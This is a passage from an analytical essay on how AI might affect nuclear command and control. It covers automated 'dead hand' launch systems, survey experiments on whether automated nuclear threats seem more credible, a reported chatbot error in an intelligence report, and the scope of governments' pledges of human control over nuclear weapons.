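The fear that AI will find flaws in software is therefore mostly a reason to keep software out of the launch path and rely on sealed orders, couriers, buried cable and officers who already have authority to launch. North Korea's reliance on telephones and couriers may be an advantage here, though an enemy can still bomb a telephone exchange or intercept a messenger.

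The defender can use the same tools, and Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is doing so. The Federation of American Scientists counts the search for flaws among the less risky uses of AI. A weaker state could run an open model on its own code to look for flaws, but it would gain less if its adversary had a better model, more experts and more time.

### The leader as a target

The killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026 was a warning to rulers who keep the launch decision to themselves. Whether or not AI helped to find him, software that combines phone records, camera footage and satellite images should make leaders easier to locate. This threat strengthens the case for a dead hand because it makes a launch order less likely to arrive without making the launchers less likely to survive. With the invented figures above, suppose launchers have a 90% chance of survival and the danger to the leader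 cuts the chance of an order arriving from 50% to 20%. The chance of retaliation is then 18% without a dead hand and 81% with one.

Pre-delegation could produce much the same improvement without automation. The choice between the two depends on whether the leader fears disloyal officers more than a faulty system, and frontier AI doesn't change that comparison much. North Korea can already detect its leader's death without AI, because his staff would notice.

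AI may also shorten wars. Horowitz describes how a state might fear losing a fast conventional war before its leaders could consider nuclear use, and respond with pre-delegation or launch on warning. Pakistan already plans for an Indian attack that would unfold over two to four days. If AI shortened this to hours, Pakistan would have a serious reason to give field commanders authority over short-range nuclear weapons. Horowitz also gives the counterargument that war plans with a nuclear option already assume the conventional fighting has gone badly.

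The same reasoning is much weaker for missile warning. Singer worries that hypersonic weapons guided with the help of AI will cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Missiles fired from Delhi at Islamabad, or from Seoul at Pyongyang, would already arrive in less than ten minutes.

### Whether this changes the choice

Vaddi, McGuire and Singer all give reasons to think that frontier AI changes little about automated launch. The technology for it has existed for decades, and McGuire counts only one country, Russia, that has automated the decision. He says that Russia did so because it didn't trust its people to carry out the order. Singer adds that armed forces buy AI for tasks that change by the minute, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese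 military, none of which was for nuclear decisions. (A secret project might not appear in such a list.)

This is a strong argument about means, but it is less informative about reasons. If the technology was always available and only one state used it, a state's circumstances must explain the choice, and AI can change those circumstances. McGuire's explanation also needs a qualification. Perimeter probably needs a crew to order the launch, so the Soviet leadership must have trusted at least a few officers.

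Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI, while those that feel vulnerable may accept a less reliable system in return for speed or endurance. He names North Korea and "even Pakistan" as states that might find automation more tempting than others would, and calls this an empirical question. His argument covers automation in general, including early warning and uncrewed nuclear weapons, rather than dead hands specifically. The calculation above shows that a state that fears for its launchers has better options than a dead hand.

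In his account, people tend to overestimate a new technology early on, distrust it after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. A weaker state could overestimate its adversary's AI in the same way and change its nuclear posture because of a tracking system that doesn't work. AI would then have changed the state's reasons to automate without making it more vulnerable.

A third view is that automation is the wrong thing to worry about. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge, by flooding leaders with information and speeding up a crisis. Even accurate information may not help, because people struggle to feel the difference between a large number of deaths and a much larger one.

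To illustrate this, they cite a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. It described a war with Iran that American ground troops could win, and offered a nuclear strike on a city as a quicker alternative. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, apparently because 100,000 deaths seemed moderate compared with 2 million.

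The experiment didn't involve AI, and the participants weren't officials. Some of the rise may have come from asking the same people a second time. But the result suggests that when a language model writes a list of options for military staff, including an extreme option for completeness could make a smaller nuclear strike look reasonable, even if every figure in the list is correct.

The Chinese ship incident of spring 2026 is more direct evidence, and this time the information was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that American forces had prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary of their story, an analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer after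 combining public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The account rests on anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". People also make such mistakes without AI, and checks on intelligence didn't reliably stop them before. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, which didn't exist. In the ship case, AI let one analyst turn a guess into an official-looking document more quickly. Catching the error took time and access to the original intelligence, and a weaker nuclear state may have little of either. One of CNAS's three main risk factors is the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and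 a state with few other sources of intelligence is the most likely to have that problem.

The second and third views can reinforce each other. Slovic and Lin imagine an AI system that correctly reports that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official who reads a threat into the report. A state that feared AI could find its launchers would move them, so its attempt to protect its weapons could look like preparation to use them.

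### What would count as evidence

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The old technology suffices, so AI changes little | A new dead hand turns out to use written rules and familiar sensors | A state gives launch authority to a trained model because written rules couldn't make the judgement |
| AI changes vulnerability, and so the choice | An attacker quickly destroys nearly all of an opponent's mobile launchers, and other states then delegate or automate | Launchers keep firing through long AI-assisted hunts, and threatened states leave their launch arrangements alone |
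| The main danger is AI's influence on judgement | Experienced staffs choose nuclear options more often with a language model than without one | Officers catch errors in AI-written reports as often as errors in human ones |

If North Korea built a rule-based dead hand, it would show that the old technology was sufficient, but Kim might still have ordered it because he feared American AI. Analysts would need to know what prompted the decision, and its timing would be one clue. For example, North Korea's law on automatic retaliation dates from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kim may already have worried about drones and image recognition, but today's language models can't have been the reason for that law.

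## How the label "AI" affects nuclear threats and pledges of human control

A nuclear threat depends on what the adversary believes, so a state might benefit from announcing an automated launch system it hadn't built. The best evidence on this comes from three survey experiments in Britain, in which automated threats were somewhat more persuasive than ordinary ones. But the experiments always used the words "artificial intelligence" when describing the automated threat, so the results can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of automation. Whether some official promises of human control would apply to a dead hand also depends on whether it counts as "artificial intelligence".

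### Why a machine might be easier to believe

It is hard for a state to convincingly threaten another nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would invite its own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, and the other driver, on seeing this, must swerve to avoid a crash.

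*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this idea to automation. A computer takes into account that a launch would be suicidal only if someone has programmed it to. A leader who gives the decision to a computer therefore gives up more control than one who gives it to a general, because the general can still refuse.

In the study, a threat is credible if people in the target country think the other side will carry it out, and effective if it makes them more willing to back down. Credibility and effectiveness usually go together, but they did not among the politicians who took part.

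The imaginary machine in the experiments would use nuclear weapons first, in response to conventional weapons. This makes it different from a dead hand such as Perimeter, which is meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Few people doubt that a country would want to retaliate after such an attack, but they may doubt that it still could, and the experiments did not test that.

### The Estonia scenario

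Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

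One group then read that Putin would make the final decision and that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. Another group read that the response would be "completely automated" and that Russia's "artificial intelligence systems would automatically launch a nuclear weapon" if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. This group also read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and that intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

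In September 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to 800 British adults. On average, those who read the automated version rated the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed Putin's red line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin deciding. In the automated group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% in the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing it.

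The difference in strong opposition is real but imprecise. Some of the 800 participants read a third version, with a vaguer threat. If participants were spread evenly across the three versions, about 53 people were strongly opposed in one group and about 29 in the other, and the margin of error on the 9-point gap is about 6 points either way.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to hurt Russia by making Britons see it as a greater threat, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference on any of these. The explicit nuclear threat already made participants feel so threatened that automation could add little.

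In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report that both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the ambiguous one. The automated threat also had the drawbacks they had expected when compared with the ambiguous threat. These comparisons give some idea of how much wording can matter, since a leader can make a threat more explicit without buying any equipment.

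### Fear of accidents

Participants who read the automated version also put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the red line, more than 13 points higher. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help Russia, because a frightened opponent may back down. It could also have the opposite effect. What a country gains in safety by backing down is

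reduction in risk = P(nuclear use | NATO crosses the line) − P(nuclear use | NATO does not cross)

Automation raised the first probability by about 12 points and the second by about 13, so the difference between them hardly changed. Someone reasoning only from these numbers would consider the automated threat more dangerous but would have no more reason to give in to it.

People don't usually reason this way, and some may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down. But the calculation shows a weakness in the steering-wheel argument. If a machine might fire regardless of what the other side does, the other side has less reason to obey. To coerce an opponent, an automated system has to seem certain to fire if the opponent disobeys and unlikely to fire otherwise. The participants thought it was more likely to fire in both cases.

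### Milder wording and Members of Parliament

For the second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They thought those sentences might have exaggerated the contrast, since a real system could have an override. Automation still made the threat more credible to a new sample of about 1,060 people. Participants were again less willing to cross the red line, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

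The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 British Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% in both versions |
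| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accident | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs thought Russia was no more likely to launch under the automated threat, but their willingness to defy it fell by 9 points, a net change of about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz call the results across the three studies "somewhat inconsistent" and say that the lack of an effect on credibility makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

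They offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. One is uncertainty. Of two MPs who both estimate the risk at 39%, the one who is less sure of the estimate may be more cautious, especially as nobody can bargain with a computer. The other is political cover. An MP who backed down could more easily justify it to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated system. If political cover is the reason, the description of the system matters more than how it works, because blaming an AI is a better excuse than blaming a timer and a relay.

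The design may also have influenced the answers, because an MP who reads the two versions one after the other can see what has changed and may feel that the answer should change too. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found such designs reliable, and the identical 39% estimates suggest that the MPs weren't simply reacting to the contrast on every question.

### What the word "AI" may have done

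Take away the label, and the automated threat in the Estonia scenario is one line:

IF early warning detects a NATO missile launch OR a deployment of strike aircraft, THEN launch.

That is a rule-based system, with a simpler rule than those reported for Perimeter. Software trained on examples might help with the detection, perhaps by recognising strike aircraft in satellite images, but the scenario doesn't mention any such software. The participants knew only that the system was "artificial intelligence", and none read about the same rule without those words. The second study removed the sentence about the computer's final decision but kept the label. All three studies therefore compare a human decision with one made by a machine labelled AI, and can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the label.

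Schwartz and Horowitz write that states can automate nuclear processes with "hard-coded and rules-based computer systems, such as Dead Hand", or with machine learning, and they use "AI" to mean machine learning. Nothing in the scenario shows that its launch system is AI by that definition. The abstract of the 2025 version attributes the advantage to threats "backed by AI integration", whereas the published abstract attributes it to "automated nuclear threats". The published wording is closer to what they tested, but neither wording fixes the scenario's unsupported use of the label "AI".

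It isn't obvious whether the label "AI" would make a nuclear threat more or less convincing. On the steering-wheel argument, it should make the threat less convincing. A system that follows a fixed rule can't decide against launching, but one that sounds intelligent might recognise that a launch would be a catastrophe and hold back. A participant who thinks of AI as a kind of judgement could therefore find "a relay will fire the missile" more convincing than "an AI will fire the missile".

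The label could also strengthen the threat by making it more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz explain why they expected people to worry about accidents by citing the flight-control software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, ChatGPT's errors, and films about machines that start nuclear wars. The Boeing software followed fixed rules and ChatGPT is a language model, so they share little except that both can fail. The first study took place ten months after ChatGPT's release, when many people would have thought of it when they read "artificial intelligence systems".

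Schwartz and Horowitz found no consistent difference between the reactions of people who knew more about AI and people who knew less. This counts against a large label effect, because the two groups would probably have reacted differently if the words "artificial intelligence" had caused most of the reaction. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who knows a lot about chatbots may know nothing about launch systems.

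The automated threat differed from the original in its trigger as well as its label. Russia's original threat applied to NATO weapons used "against its forces in Estonia". The automated trigger covered any NATO missile launch that Russia detected, and any deployment of strike aircraft. Read literally, it could have fired when aircraft took off on a training flight. A broader trigger is a good reason to expect more launches and more accidents, whether a computer or an officer applies it.

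### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would change only who or what responds, and keep the trigger, the intelligence agencies' confirmation and the text length the same. Five versions would be enough.

| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Leader | Putin will decide whether to launch |
| Officers | Commanders have standing orders to launch if the trigger occurs |
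| Unlabelled machine | An automatic system will launch if the trigger occurs |
| Labelled machine | An artificial intelligence system will launch if the trigger occurs |
| Trained judgement | An AI system trained on past military data will launch if it judges that the trigger has occurred |

Comparing the leader with the unlabelled machine would measure the effect of automation. The effect of the label would be the difference between the two machines that follow identical rules, only one of which is labelled AI. Comparing that labelled machine with the system that uses trained judgement would show whether people care how an AI system works once they know it is one. The comparison includes officers with standing orders because pre-delegation is the main alternative to a machine. If standing orders were as credible as automation, a leader would have no reason to accept the extra risk of a technical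 fault.

Such an experiment would need many more people, because a label probably has a smaller effect than a change from human to machine. With the usual standards for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where *d* is the effect and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 30 points, which is plausible for guesses between 0% and 100%, about 93 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 12.3 points. An effect of 4 points needs about 880 per group, or 4,400 people for five groups. That is affordable with the public but impossible with MPs, since the House of Commons has only 650. Researchers could show each MP several versions, but an MP who saw the same rule with and without the words "artificial intelligence" would easily guess what the study was about.

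### What a weaker state could gain from the claim

Participants in the Estonia studies read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system existed. A real government would have to persuade its adversary of this. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a test or demonstration, public statements that would be embarrassing to retreat from, and private messages. They also think that an unproven claim may have some effect if the adversary thinks there is any chance it is true.

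Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 20% chance that the system exists, and that a confirmed system would raise its estimate of nuclear use by 12.3 points. If belief works in proportion, the claim alone raises the estimate by

0.2 × 12.3 ≈ 2.5 points

That isn't much, but an announcement takes almost no effort. The May 2026 reports on North Korea suggest that a state may not need to make one, because foreign newspapers presented an old legal clause as an automatic launch system without North Korea's help.

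Pakistan has more reason than North Korea to want the credibility the experiments measured. It threatens to use nuclear weapons first if India invades, but India might doubt the threat because India could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz compare their scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, including with air strikes, and Pakistan withdrew. Had Pakistan announced the rule from the Estonia scenario, the first Indian air strike would either have started a nuclear war or shown that the rule was a bluff.

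Such a claim would also have to fit what the adversary knows about the equipment. Indian officials who believe that Pakistan stores its warheads in parts at separate sites have little reason to fear that a computer will launch one without warning, whether or not the computer is called AI. North Korea's mobile launchers raise the same doubt, though a claim that their crews would receive an automatic launch order would be easier to believe than a claim that the missiles would fire themselves.

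### What the pledges cover

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Some apply to any machine, while others apply only to AI and so might not cover a rule-based dead hand.

The American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, and General Cotton repeated it to the Senate in 2025. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both a similar promise by Britain and France and the understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached on 16 November 2024. The policy statement on "positive human actions" that Hays quotes is in section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025.

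| Statement | Operative words | Limited to AI? | Would a fully automatic, rule-based dead hand breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | No | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions | No | Yes, on the natural reading |
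| United States and China, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes, unless switching the system on counts as the decision |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Yes | No, if the system isn't AI |
| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology" | No | Yes |
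| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 | Systems that integrate AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" | Yes | No, if the system isn't AI |

Paragraph 1 of the UN resolution covers nuclear command systems "including" those with AI, so it also covers those without. Paragraph 2 urges states to publish policies, but only for command systems that integrate AI. A government could publish the policy that paragraph 2 asks for and still keep a fully automatic system made of relays and timers, which would contradict only paragraph 1.

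Paragraph 2 may also not apply to the weaker states. It addresses "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it did not ask North Korea, Pakistan, India or Israel to publish anything.

Whether section 1638 would apply to a dead hand depends on what counts as AI. The US defence act for fiscal year 2019 defines AI very broadly, to include any artificial system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". A dead hand with no crew arguably fits that description, even though it doesn't learn. Under a definition based on machine learning, it would fall outside the section. Congress probably didn't mean to permit a rule-based dead hand, since the section is based on the assumption that positive human action is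 required and addresses AI as one particular threat to that requirement.

### When the human decides

Even the broader promises don't specify when the human has to decide. A leader who switches on a fully automatic system has made a decision, and could claim to have kept control by choosing the conditions in advance. The words "informing and executing" best address this problem, because they require people to be involved in carrying out the decision as well as in making it. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision, so a leader could more easily satisfy it by switching on such a system.

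The American wording has a different gap, because it covers the president's decisions and a dead hand is meant for a situation in which the president may be dead. A lawyer could argue that in that case there is no presidential decision to execute. The obvious reply is that the president made the decision when the system was switched on, but that raises the problem of the switch again.

Perimeter would probably satisfy all of these promises if a human crew does order the launch. Its compliance is least certain on "informing", because the crew depend on the machine's own panel. An AI-written summary that nobody has checked against the original intelligence would raise the same problem, even if the president still made the decision.

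A promise could avoid these problems by describing what the machine does instead of what kind of machine it is. For example, a state could promise that no machine will order or carry out a nuclear launch unless an authorised person decides to launch after the attack has begun. This would apply equally to a timer, a trained classifier and a language model, and would still allow Britain's letters of last resort, because a captain and crew carry them out. It would be as hard to verify as the existing promises. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, the understandings between governments are political, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

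### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states, and the others from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained.

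| State | Public promise of human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | None | Against |
| Israel | None | Against |
| Pakistan | Yes, in some form | Abstained |
| India | Yes, in some form | Abstained |
| China | Yes, with the United States | Abstained |
| Russia | Disputed | Against |
| United States, Britain, France | Yes | Against |

Russia's entry is disputed. The count of seven nuclear-armed states that have made some kind of promise of human control includes Russia, but Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has made no such pledge. The disagreement is probably over how firm a statement has to be to count. Pakistan's and India's promises may be open to the same doubt, and the resolution quotes neither.

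The votes are poor evidence of what any state plans to automate, because the United States, Britain and France voted against a demand for human control that closely resembles their own promises. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with the Trump administration's opposition to international controls on AI. It quotes the American objection to a separate resolution on military AI, which was that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". If the same objection explains the vote on nuclear command, the AI label in the resolution's title may have reduced support among governments that accept the principle of human control.

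North Korea's reason for voting against the resolution is also unclear. It may have wanted to keep the option of automatic retaliation, or simply to reject any UN demand about its nuclear weapons. Its 2022 law did not force it to vote no, because officers could carry out the law under standing orders, which would be compatible with human control.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI and other new technologies in command and early-warning systems, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

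Pakistan's separate storage of its warheads currently gives a stronger assurance than its promise of human control or its abstention. North Korea has not made such a promise or shown that it stores its warheads separately.
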